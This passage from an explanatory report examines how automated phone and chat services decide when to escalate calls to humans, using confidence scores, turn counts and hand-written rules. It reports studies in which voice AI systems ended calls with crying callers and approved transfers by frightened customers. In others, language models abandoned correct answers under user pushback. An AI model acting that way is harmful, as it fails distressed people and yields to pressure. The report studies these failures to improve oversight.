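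The proposed remedy compares the network's summary of each new picture with its summaries of training pictures it correctly put in the same class, focusing on the parts that tend to have little effect on softmax confidence. It then combines this measure of how unusual the picture is with softmax confidence. In all but a handful of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, the combination ranked errors at least as well as softmax confidence alone. The gains were largest for weaker networks and naturally unusual pictures, and small where softmax confidence already ranked errors well. A voice system could apply a similar check to the text of a reply, but these tests covered only images.

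### Confident answers to misheard words

Other confident errors start in speech recognition, before the classifier runs. Suppose a man says, "I do have a fever," and the speech recogniser transcribes it as "I don't have a fever." The transcript is clear, so the classifier might score "no symptom" five points above "symptom", which gives a confidence of 0.99.

That confidence is a reasonable estimate of how likely "no symptom" is given the text, but it assumes the text is correct. Another caller may really have said, "I don't have a fever." If the classifier receives only the text, it gets the same input for both callers and must give them the same confidence. Changing the temperature or threshold can't separate the two callers, and neither can a better classifier that uses only that text.

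A classifier's confidence score can leave out the speech recogniser's uncertainty about what the caller said. Many recognisers can produce several possible transcripts with a probability for each. Suppose one gives "I don't have a fever" a probability of 0.55 and "I do have a fever" 0.45, and the classifier would be 99% confident in its label for either sentence. If the system passes on only the likelier transcript, the confidence in "no symptom" is 0.99. If it weighs both transcripts, the confidence is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 0.55. With almost any threshold, the system would accept the call at 0.99 but send it to a reviewer at 0.55.

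Combining the two stages works only if the recogniser's probabilities are informative. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong transcript, the combined result is still a confident error. Reading the recorded answer back to the caller may then work better, because the caller knows what they said.

### One verifier, two different results

In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) examine when low confidence helps. They built a verifier, a language model that reads a conversation and checks whether an AI agent followed a list of rules. For each rule, it uses softmax to divide the probability among "yes", "no" and "not applicable". They trained versions of it for two very different tests.

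DynaBench consists of 543 dialogues with an average of about 14 rules each, and the agent breaks a rule in about half of the dialogues. The researchers measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged dialogues that contain a violation. Recall is the catch rate, here the share of dialogues with a violation that are flagged. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

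The verifier alone had an F1 score of 0.893. Having a larger language model recheck the 25% of dialogues with the lowest confidence raised F1 to 0.928, and rechecking every dialogue raised it to 0.946. Rechecking the least confident quarter thus achieved about two-thirds of the gain from rechecking them all, whereas a random quarter would have achieved roughly a quarter of it. These figures are slightly inflated because the verifier's threshold was tuned on the test dialogues. With a threshold chosen in advance, the verifier alone scored 0.885.

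The other test used 50 real phone calls in which an automated assistant checked people's insurance benefits. The rules required the assistant, for example, to ask for a reference number. Versions of the verifier and similar models marked 19% to 26% of the violations as compliant. The verifier's softmax confidence was at least 0.9 for most of the violations it missed.

The assistant broke at least one rule in 37 of the 50 calls. The verifier flagged a violation in 84.7% of those calls, and reviewing the most uncertain 30% of all calls raised the share caught only to 87.4%. Reviewers would have to check 15 calls to find about one more call with a violation. Picking 15 calls at random would raise the share to about 89% on average, so uncertainty was no better than chance here, though the difference between 87% and 89% is meaningless with so few calls.

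| | DynaBench | Insurance calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations tested | 543 | 50 |
| Training examples for the test | 75,031 | About 2,000, from synthetic calls |
| Precision of the verifier alone | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Recall of the verifier alone | 94.9% | 75.1% |
| Second look | Larger model checks 25% | Review of 30% |
| Effect | F1 from 0.893 to 0.928 | Bad calls caught from 84.7% to 87.4% |

The precision and recall figures suggest part of the explanation, although they are per dialogue in DynaBench and per rule in the insurance calls. In DynaBench, the verifier missed only about 14 of the 267 dialogues with a violation and wrongly flagged about 50 of the others. A second opinion could raise F1 a good deal just by clearing the wrongly flagged dialogues. The insurance result counts only bad calls that the verifier missed, so clearing a wrongly flagged call would not improve it.

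Training probably matters too. The insurance version was trained on synthetic calls and then used on real ones, and this kind of change tends to produce confident errors. Pitis and colleagues noticed that its results on synthetic calls stopped improving early in training while its accuracy on real calls continued to rise, so the two sets clearly differed. The insurance version also had far fewer training examples. The researchers did not vary these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

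Checking for disagreement between models would not have solved the problem, because three versions of the insurance verifier, trained from different random starting points, all missed the same 4 of the 37 bad calls. To catch every bad call, a person would have had to review all the calls in which the verifier found no violation. These made up only 34% of the calls because violations were so common. In a symptom-checking service, where nearly all calls appear to have no violations, the same policy would mean reviewing almost every call.

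### Confidence when a language model writes free text

A class softmax requires a fixed list of answers. The classifiers in NAVER's newer CareCall service have such a list, even though a language model generates the conversation. But if a language model writes the record itself, for example "No fever, but dizzy since Tuesday," there is no list of all possible summaries from which to take the largest probability.

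Each time the model chooses a token, which is a word or part of a word, it uses softmax to give every possible token a probability. One measure of confidence is the average probability of the chosen tokens, as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026). This average can stay high even when the model is unsure of an important word. If 19 tokens in a 20-token summary have a probability of 0.99 and the word "no" in "no fever" has a probability of only 0.55, the average is still 0.97. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives long answers low scores, so 20 tokens at 0.95 each score 0.36. Token probability also depends on wording, because it is split between phrases such as "no fever" and "normal temperature" even though a nurse might treat them as the same answer.

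Another approach, called P(True), is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true or false. If "True" has a probability of 0.60 as the next token and "False" has 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. This scores the answer as a whole, which avoids averaging over unimportant words, but the model may repeat the mistake it made when writing the answer.

A system can estimate confidence from agreement among samples, without access to the model's probabilities. It runs the model on the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how many answers match the one it will use. If 7 of 10 match, the confidence is 0.7. The extra answers cost money and take time, though the delay matters less after a call than while someone is waiting on the line. The system can also misjudge whether two differently worded summaries agree.

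The easiest confidence score to obtain is stated confidence, where the system prompts the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The model generates this rating as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's accuracy.

None of these measures is best everywhere. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods on 583 medical cases from three collections in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. They gave language models between 1% and 100% of the information in each case, asked for a diagnosis and checked whether confidence matched correctness. Some methods that ask the model about its own certainty did better than those based on token probabilities or agreement in the two collections based on doctor-patient conversations, but they did markedly worse on cases adapted from medical exams.

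Ren and colleagues argue that a medical system should also check whether it has enough information. Their method retrieves a description of the suspected disease and compares it with what the patient has said, looking for symptoms that support the diagnosis, contradict it or have not been mentioned. On one collection, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) applies a related idea across turns by asking the model whether the evidence so far is enough to settle the answer.

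*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which the best confidence measure depended on the evaluation metric. It tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, on 50 hard science questions. Agreement among samples correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence had the lowest average error rate across different shares of accepted answers. With only 50 questions, any of these differences could be due to chance. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that whether token probability or stated confidence appears better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical, which may be why earlier studies disagreed.

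Training also affects a language model's confidence. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after initial training on large amounts of text, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can both make calibration worse. Developers use these techniques to make models more helpful and capable, so a service should test confidence on the finished model it plans to use, with real calls if possible.

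Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a system in which a small language model carries out tasks such as managing a calendar and passes difficult steps to a larger one. To decide which steps to pass on, the system combines token probabilities, margin and agreement among samples with other clues, such as whether an action could do damage. In a test of 100 tasks with several steps each, it completed 69% of the tasks while passing on 30% of the steps. It completed 60% when the same share of steps was chosen at random. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 18.8 percentage points, so the advantage over random escalation is promising but uncertain. Younesi also warns that a system that ranks steps well but is poorly calibrated can escalate more often than its budget allows, which in a phone service would mean more calls than the staff can handle.

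*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats token entropy and margin only as raw evidence. The proposed system learns from past successes and failures to estimate from this evidence the chance that an answer will be correct, and it can hand over to a stronger model before finishing the answer. Shaikh identifies confident errors as the main limit, because the system does not hand over when its estimated chance of success is high.

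## Call length: what the number of turns reveals and hides

When a caller and an automated system misunderstand each other, the call usually gets longer. A man who mumbles his answer about fever hears the question again. He may rephrase, which gives the classifier another unfamiliar sentence. If the system reads back a wrong answer for confirmation, he has to reject it and start again. Each of these adds turns. Because counting turns doesn't depend on the classifier's scores, a turn count can flag a call even when every reply had a high softmax confidence.

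Errors also tend to cluster. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five language models the questions from 238 real conversations between patients and doctors on an online forum. GPT-5 answered wrongly 6.3% of the time when its previous answer was fully correct, and 38.6% of the time when its previous answer was wrong. Some patients may ask harder questions throughout, so this doesn't prove that one error causes another. But if errors cluster the same way in phone calls, a second failed exchange is stronger evidence of trouble than the first.

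### Four measures of length

The total number of turns is the easiest measure to record, but it depends heavily on the script. "Extra turns" corrects for this by subtracting the fewest turns the script needs to reach the same point.

A count of repeated prompts shows which question went wrong but leaves out turns the caller adds, such as "No, I said I *do* have a fever." Elapsed time includes silences and long replies, so it can reveal that someone is struggling to answer, but it also rises when a person speaks slowly. The AT&T predictor kept running counts of events such as repeated prompts. Lee and colleagues say only that CareCall used the number of turns, which could mean total turns or extra ones.

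### Extra turns in a two-question script

CareCall asks whether it is a good time to talk, asks two questions about symptoms, and closes with some advice. The shortest complete call therefore has seven turns, made up of three questions, three replies and a closing message. In the two sample calls that Lee and colleagues print, neither person reported a symptom. Both calls have nine turns because the system asked twice whether it was a good time.

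A trigger of "more than eight turns" would flag both calls. A trigger of "three turns more than expected" would flag neither, because each has only two extra turns. Repeating a question normally adds two turns, the question and the reply, so this trigger allows one repeated question but flags a call with two. The table compares the two triggers on the sample calls and on four invented ones.

| Call | Turns | Fewest turns to get that far | Extra turns | More than eight turns | Three or more extra turns |
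|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sample call | 9 | 7 | 2 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Fever question asked three times, call completed | 11 | 7 | 4 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Fever question asked three times, caller hangs up after the third reply | 8 | 4 | 4 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Caller hangs up after the first reply | 2 | 2 | 0 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| "I do have a fever" misheard as "I don't", call completed | 7 | 7 | 0 | Not flagged | Not flagged |

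The fixed trigger also stops working when the script changes. If the health centre added questions about taste and medicine, the shortest complete call would have 11 turns and the trigger would flag every complete call. The expected number of turns must also depend on the route each call takes, because CareCall asks people who report a respiratory problem which symptom they have, so their shortest call has nine turns.

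Counting extra turns doesn't make long and short scripts fully comparable, because a long script has more opportunities for a harmless repeat. Suppose each question has an independent 5% chance of needing one repeat. About 0.7% of three-question calls would then have two or more repeats, compared with about 26% of twenty-question calls. A long script therefore needs a larger allowance for repeats, or a separate count for each question.

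### Short calls with errors and long calls without them

Both triggers miss the calls in the last two rows of the table. Hang-ups were common in CareCall, and a caller who hangs up immediately leaves one of the shortest logs. A fluent misunderstanding adds no turns unless the caller notices it, and many callers can't because they never hear what the system recorded.

Talkative callers sometimes create the opposite problem. In CareCall's sample calls, the talkative person gave longer replies without adding turns, because the system waited for each reply and then moved on. Chatting adds turns when it makes an answer hard to classify, or when the system mistakes a pause for the end of a reply and starts speaking too soon.

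Older people are more likely to be affected. Lee and colleagues found that older people answered more freely, and that differences in their speech and pronunciation made them harder for the software to understand. Some also expressed their feelings to the automated voice. Their calls could set off both the turn trigger and the confidence trigger for the same reason. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition system that passes low-confidence cases to a larger model. The system passed on longer utterances more often in two of the three datasets tested.

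Flagging older people's calls more often can be justified. In early June 2020, people over 60 made up about 23% of South Korea's confirmed COVID-19 cases but 92% of its deaths, so missing a symptom in this group was especially dangerous. If the software misunderstands older people more often, it should escalate more of their calls. But if the trigger also flags them more often when the software has understood them correctly, it is unfair and wastes staff time. A health centre could check for this by comparing false-flag rates across age groups.

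A service that phones the same person twice a day could also compare each call with that person's usual number of extra turns, so that it doesn't flag someone every day for being chatty. But if the system has misunderstood a person from the beginning, their baseline would be high, and the calls that most needed review would look normal.

### Why a turn trigger fires late

In the two-question script, the "more than eight turns" rule cannot flag a call until the ninth turn, when a smooth call would already have ended. If the fever question fails, the "three extra turns" rule flags the call at the seventh turn, just as the system starts to ask that question for the third time. For live transfer, it would be better to offer a person after the second failed reply than to ask again. Even then, the least patient callers may have hung up.

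A limit of six exchanges would have affected at most 3% of the AT&T calls, because few went beyond five. A lower limit flags calls sooner, but it also flags more people who only needed to hear a question again. The delay from a higher limit matters much less when reviewers check calls after they end.

### Accuracy loss over several turns

Language models also make more mistakes when information arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks, such as maths problems and database queries, into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task at once.

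Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often proposed an answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after new information arrived. In a smaller experiment with two models, the problem appeared even in two-turn conversations.

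Newer models still have this weakness. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o, which Laban and colleagues had also tested, lost 19.3. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss when models answer questions that require several facts, whether or not they can search for documents.

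Li and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations are harder just because they contain more text. They replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the length of the original. In 264 conversations, the short version raised the average score by 6.9 points and the long version by 6.8, so the content of the earlier replies affected the score but their length apparently did not. Removing that content does not always help, though. In a larger set of tasks marked only as right or wrong, the short version corrected 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the tasks that had succeeded to fail.

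The loss has other explanations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of it to models misreading what users mean, and notes that the simulated users did not correct wrong assumptions. A real caller who objects to a mistake makes the call longer but gives the system a chance to recover, and a short call may contain an error that the caller let pass. In the medical conversations, Munnangi and Savage attribute most of the decline to later questions being harder. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and replacing its earlier answers with the doctors' answers lowered the third score further, to 50.0.

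These results matter more for newer systems than for CareCall, whose two separate classifiers did not need to combine facts from different turns. A language model must combine them if it lets patients tell their story in any order and then writes a summary. Giving the model all of the user's information again at the end partly helps. In Laban and colleagues' test on four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved with everything in one message.

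### Testing confidence with empty turns

A system should usually become more confident in its answer when a caller gives more information, but not just because the conversation has continued. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tests both points with four datasets in which clues accumulate. In 20Q, the model guesses a hidden thing from answers to yes-or-no questions, and in GUESS it identifies a city from answers to open questions. GRACE and TRICKME contain quiz questions with increasingly specific clues.

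The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models, asking for a guess and a confidence score at every turn. They grouped turns at similar stages, such as halfway through a conversation, and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each stage. Stated confidence and P(True) often differed from accuracy by 40 percentage points or more. P(Sufficient), the question of whether the evidence so far settles the answer, gave the best results. With the larger Llama model, its average gap was 5.3 points on GUESS and 13.1 on 20Q.

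Part of this advantage may come from the difficulty of the games. The models got only 13% to 19% of their guesses right in GUESS, so a measure that usually gives low values will look well calibrated there. Averages for each stage also don't measure ranking.

In the placebo test, the researchers replaced a real clue with an exchange that added no information, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering yes. The table shows the average change in each confidence measure across the four models, in percentage points.

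| Measure | 20Q, empty turn | 20Q, real clue | GUESS, empty turn | GUESS, real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Agreement among samples | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

Most measures did not rise much after an empty turn. The clear exception was P(True) in GUESS, which rose by 11.8 points for the smaller Llama model and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. P(Sufficient) was the best measure on average at separating real clues from empty turns, but for the larger Qwen model in GUESS, it fell by 13.0 points after a real clue, slightly more than after an empty turn.

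A remark such as "Sorry, I was just making tea" is a phone call's equivalent of an empty turn. A doubtful call may go unreviewed if the remark raises the system's confidence above the threshold, or a call may be flagged unnecessarily if the remark lowers it. Confidence and turn count are therefore not fully independent signals when the language model receives the whole conversation.

### Calibration after a user objects

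A turn that pushes the model to change its answer can do more harm than an empty one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small language models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the calibration error of token probability rose from 6.4% on the first turn to 26.4% on the second, as the model became much too confident. Across the three question sets, in nearly a quarter of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

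*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that the effect depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and a simulated user then told the model it was wrong and suggested an incorrect answer. The table covers the 195 questions for which all measures were available.

| Measure | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 50% → 38% | 56% → 73% |
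| Token probability | 23% → 41% | 85% → 63% |
| P(True) | 22% → 20% | 85% → 86% |

Token probability became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. P(True) still ranked answers well here, although empty turns in GUESS inflated it more easily than the other measures.

A turn count doesn't show what the user said, which matters more than whether there was another turn. The model initially got 81 of Tran's 200 questions wrong. Asking it to answer again corrected none, while telling it the right answer corrected 65. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative corrected 12 but turned 71 right answers into wrong ones.

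There is little evidence on more capable models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns, without disputing those answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about 3 points, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. Each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, and GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 5.9% on the fourth turn to 62.9% on the fifth, so the study can't establish a trend.

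### Thresholds that vary by turn

A single confidence threshold works equally well throughout a call only if a given confidence score means the same chance of error at every turn. In Tran's results, when the user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, average token probability rose by 0.14, while the number of right answers fell from 119 to 114. The same threshold would probably have accepted more wrong answers on the second turn than on the first.

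Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training two versions of a small network to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. One learned from all turns pooled, and the other learned to match the accuracy at each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia questions, the pooled version had a calibration error of 6.6% on the first turn and 21.3% on the second. The version trained by turn had errors of 5.0% and 2.3%. The method requires the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

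A classifier that receives only the latest reply avoids some of these problems, because earlier turns can't change its scores. But people whose speech is hardest for the system to process are more likely to hear a question twice, and some people may give a simpler answer the second time just to move on. The two Dutch cataract patients said no when the system repeated its question about floaters, and their replies were easy to classify but wrong. A confidence of 0.90 may therefore deserve less trust after a repeat than on the first attempt.

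One solution is to calibrate first replies and replies to repeated questions separately, then apply the same threshold to both. Suppose first replies need no correction and replies to repeated questions need a temperature of 2. A calibrated threshold of 0.90 then corresponds to a raw softmax value of 0.90 for a first reply and 0.988 for a reply to a repeated question. Designers can get the same result by setting the two raw thresholds directly. They can also send the call to a person after a second failure, whatever the confidence score.

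In a scripted call, setting thresholds by question and attempt makes more sense than setting them by turn number, because the fifth turn might be the first question about coughing in one call and the second repeat of the opening question in another. But such fine divisions need a lot of data. If 3% of 10,000 labelled replies follow a repeated question, designers have 300 examples, and at an error rate of 10% only about 30 are wrong. That may be enough to fit one temperature for all repeats, but probably not a separate threshold for every question and attempt.

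## Rule-based detectors: keywords, failed questions and requests for a person

Designers usually write rules by hand, such as escalating a call after a second failed question, but software can also learn them from past calls. Alongside its other signals, CareCall had what Lee and colleagues call a "rule-based uncertainty detector with a threshold", but they do not publish its rules. The threshold suggests that the detector counted or scored several warning signs instead of flagging a call at the first one.

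### Five kinds of rule

Different rules check different parts of a call. The table gives an example of each kind of rule and a harmless call that might also trigger it.

| What the rule checks | Example of a condition | Harmless call that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The reply contains "chest pain" | "No chest pain, thanks" |
| Events in the dialogue | The classifier cannot label two replies in a row | A bad line that clears on the third attempt |
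| Contradictions | "No fever", then "38.5 degrees" | "It was 38.5 degrees last week" |
| Requests for a person | "Can I talk to a nurse?" | "Can I talk to a nurse at my check-up on Friday?" |
| Topics the system must not handle | A question about changing a dose of medicine | "Didn't I tell you my doctor changed the dose?" |

Keyword rules are the easiest to write, but they often flag calls by mistake because people name symptoms to say they don't have them.

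Rules about events don't depend on the caller saying particular words, but the way a rule is worded can change which calls it flags. Suppose a woman's first answer about fever fails and her second works, and then the same happens with the question about coughing. A rule that looks for two failures in a row would not flag her call, but a rule that looks for two failures anywhere in the call would.

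Contradictions are harder to detect because the software has to treat "thirty-eight and a half" and "38.5" as the same number and work out whether the caller means now or last week.

When someone asks for a person, the software only has to recognise the request, because the caller has already decided that they need one.

Topic rules prevent the software from handling subjects that its designers don't trust it with. Similarly, when CareCall asked its follow-up question about respiratory symptoms, it sent the log to a public servant without classifying the answer.

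### A detector with a score and a threshold

A detector can act at once on some conditions and add up points for others. The weights in this example are invented.

```
score = 0
for each reply in the call:
    if the reply asks for a person:                   escalate now
    if the reply contains an emergency phrase:        escalate now
    if the reply raises a forbidden topic:            escalate now
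    if the reply contains a "yes" word and a denial:  add 2 to score
    if the reply contradicts an earlier answer:       add 2 to score
    if the classifier cannot label the reply:         add 1 to score

at the end of the call:
    if score >= 2:
        send the log to a reviewer, with a list of the rules it met
```

With a threshold of 2, the system flags a call after two replies that the classifier can't label or after one contradiction. Raising the threshold to 3 would give reviewers fewer logs to read, but they would no longer see calls with only a single contradiction. In a system without live transfer, such as CareCall, "escalate now" could mean putting the log at the top of the reviewers' list.

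### "Yeah. Nothing like that"

When asked about fever, the talkative person in CareCall's sample calls said "Yeah. Nothing like that", promised to report any change and added, "Too stressful."

A keyword rule that treats "yeah" as a yes would record a fever. A rule that gives priority to denials would correctly record no fever, but it would wrongly record the same for someone else who said, "Yeah. Nothing like last night, but I'm still burning up."

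The conflict rule in the pseudocode adds 2 points because the reply contains both a "yes" word and a denial. It doesn't determine which of the two meanings is correct. The person's other replies add nothing, but the 2 points are enough to reach the threshold, so the log goes to a reviewer, who can quickly see that there is no fever.

The number of calls each rule sends to reviewers depends on how often people talk like this. Suppose 1,000 people answer the fever question as follows, and all three rules send a plain "yes" to a person.

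| Reply | Number of people | Keyword rule | Denial rule | Conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (no fever) | 930 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| "Yeah. Nothing like that" (no fever) | 40 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| "Yes" (fever) | 25 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| "Yeah. Nothing like last night, but I'm still burning up" (fever) | 5 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
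| **False flags** | | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Missed cases** | | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The conflict rule raises as many false flags as the keyword rule, but it records them as 40 unclear answers instead of 40 false reports of fever. A reviewer can clear an unclear answer by reading one line.

If a classifier labelled all 45 mixed replies "no symptom" with high confidence, adding the conflict rule would send reviewers 45 more logs, in which they would find five fevers, or one per nine logs. That might be worthwhile during an epidemic, but the rule could create a lot of extra work. If 4% of CareCall's 27,808 turns had been harmless replies of this kind, the rule would have raised about 1,100 false flags, more than four times the classifiers' 257 false positives.

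A designer could make an exception for the exact phrase "nothing like that", which in this example would remove all 40 false flags without missing anyone. But it works this well only because the designer has already read the replies, and the next thousand callers will say the same thing in other ways.

### What rules add to a classifier

Rules can catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If a man says, "No, no fever, just 38.5", the classifier might give "no symptom" a confidence of 0.99 because most of the reply is an ordinary denial. A rule that looks for temperatures of 38 degrees or more would still flag the call.

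Rules also need no training data. During the pandemic, doctors found that many COVID-19 patients lost their sense of smell. A classifier would need examples of how people describe this, but an engineer could write a rule for "can't smell anything" in minutes. Someone would still have to test the rule on real calls to find out how often healthy people use the same words.

Staff can read the reason for a rule-based flag. A reviewer who sees "Yes and denial in the reply about fever" knows where to look, which they couldn't learn from a confidence score of 0.83. Designers can also use these reasons to count the false flags from each rule and rewrite or remove the worst rules.

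### Where word lists fail

A list of phrases covers only the wordings its writers thought of. A rule for "chest pain" misses "it feels like someone's sitting on my chest". Shortening the phrase to "chest" catches this reply, but also flags anyone who mentions an old chest infection.

Rules that check the transcript are affected by the same speech recognition errors as the classifier. If the recogniser turns "chest pain" into "just pain", the emergency rule finds no match. A misheard "don't" can remove the contradiction that another rule was meant to find. Rules about repeated questions are less affected, because a garbled reply often makes the system ask again.

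Word lists don't translate well either. CareCall operated in both Korea and Japan, where people often answer "yes" to a negative question when they agree with it. A healthy person who is asked "You don't have a fever?" may say the word for "yes", meaning "that's right, I don't". A system using a translated list of "yes" words would record a fever, so the designers would need to write new rules for each language or have the system ask only positive questions.

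### Voice systems that act on words and ignore tone

A rule that checks a transcript can't use the caller's tone of voice, because the transcript doesn't contain it. Some newer systems process the sound directly and answer in speech, so if a caller says "I'm fine" while crying, they could in principle respond to the crying. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four of these systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni.

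Each system played the call-taker in three scenarios. In one, an emergency dispatcher phones back after a dropped call, and the caller insists through tears that nothing is wrong. In another, a bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400, which the customer authorises in a frightened voice. In the third, a recruiter for a food drive speaks to someone who sarcastically agrees to volunteer. A language model wrote the callers' lines after a fixed opening, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. The researchers ran every scenario five times per system and repeated the tests with calm or sincere callers.

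The systems treated all 20 calls with crying callers as routine and ended them. They approved 19 of the 20 transfers by frightened callers and signed up all 20 people who volunteered sarcastically.

Three of the four systems could detect the emotion they failed to act on. When the researchers played them only the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these three labeled the emotional version that way much more often than the neutral one. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes on this test. The smaller Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did badly, and labeled the calm caller distressed in 15 of 20 attempts.

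Instructions helped only in the transfer scenario. The researchers told the systems to pay attention to how the customer sounded and not to approve a transfer on words alone if the voice suggested pressure. The four systems then escalated 15 of the 20 frightened transfers, but they also held back approval of 4 of the 20 calm ones. A milder instruction, just to pay attention to the voice, led GPT Realtime 2 to escalate three of five frightened transfers and three of five calm ones, so it would not work as a trigger. In the emergency scenario, even the stronger instruction kept the line open in only one of 20 calls with a crying caller, although the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often.

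These tests were small and used synthetic voices, and real distress may be harder or easier to detect. The emergency instructions also described the call as a "short, routine callback", which may have encouraged the systems to end it. That wording can't explain the recruitment result, because the recruitment instructions told the systems to check whether a caller who agreed was actually willing.

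One possible remedy is to ask the model a separate question about the caller's tone and have a fixed rule escalate the call if it answers "distressed". Bartelds and colleagues did not test this. It might work for a model that tells distressed voices from calm ones as well as Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did, but with Omni Flash it would flag most calm callers. Even people disagree about tone. Five human listeners recognised the intended emotion in all 15 of their judgements of emotional clips, but also heard it in 4 of 15 judgements of neutral clips.

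After-call review may also miss these failures. CareCall's public servants received a text log, which doesn't show whether a caller was crying or calm, so a reviewer would have to listen to the recording to find out.

### Language models that propose a handoff

Language models can recognise requests and symptoms in wording that no keyword list contains, but fixed rules are easier to control. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's customer-service chat system that uses both. For each message, a model identifies what the customer wants and may propose a handoff, meaning a transfer to a person. Ordinary program code then determines whether to make the handoff, based on the state of the conversation, including counts of earlier clarifying questions and requests for a person. The code also limits how many clarifying questions the model can ask.

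This design makes the system less likely to transfer someone who merely uses the word "agent", but it may force a customer who wants a person to ask more than once. The counts reset when the subject changes, so someone who asks for a person about a blocked withdrawal and then mentions a tax form might have to start again. Wu and colleagues do not publish the limits, so we can't tell how often this happens.

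They don't report how often the handoff decisions were right, either. After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations from each of this system and an older one, and judged 89.52% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of the older one's. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so some of the gap may come from differences in what they asked. The scores also cover whole conversations, so they don't show how many of the new system's failures, about 158 in total, were missed handoffs.

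NatWest, a British bank, leaves more of the decision to a language model. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat agent that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, and sorts their cases. A separate model checks for situations the agent should not handle, such as signs that a customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. Giving out a phone number would not count as escalation under the definition in *SCOPE*, since a distressed customer may never make the call.

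Atreya and colleagues tested the handoff model on a set of trigger phrases and reported precision and recall above 90% in all the main handoff scenarios. They do not say how many phrases they used or how many should have led to a handoff. The paper's larger test used about 3,000 synthetic cases based on transcripts of real phone calls. It measured how well the agent sorted cases, not whether it handed over the right ones.

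A test with prepared phrases shows that the model recognises clear descriptions of the situations its designers had in mind. It is much weaker evidence that the model will recognise a customer who hints at being in trouble over several messages. Emotional cues are also hard to grade. A language model and human experts agreed only about 60% of the time on whether conversations might frustrate a customer.

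The precision figure may not carry over to real customers either, because precision depends on the share of conversations that need a person. Suppose half of the test phrases called for a handoff. With precision and recall of 90%, the model would have wrongly flagged 10% of the other phrases. If only 2% of real customers needed a handoff, the same error rates would produce 180 correct handoffs and 980 false flags in 10,000 chats. Recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall to about 16%.

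The NatWest agent accepts only English, and a filter blocks messages in other languages. The filter protects the agent from some kinds of manipulation, but it could also block a frightened customer who switches to their first language. A rule that sent blocked messages to a person would let staff help these customers, though staff would also receive some attackers' messages.

### Legal rights to reach a person

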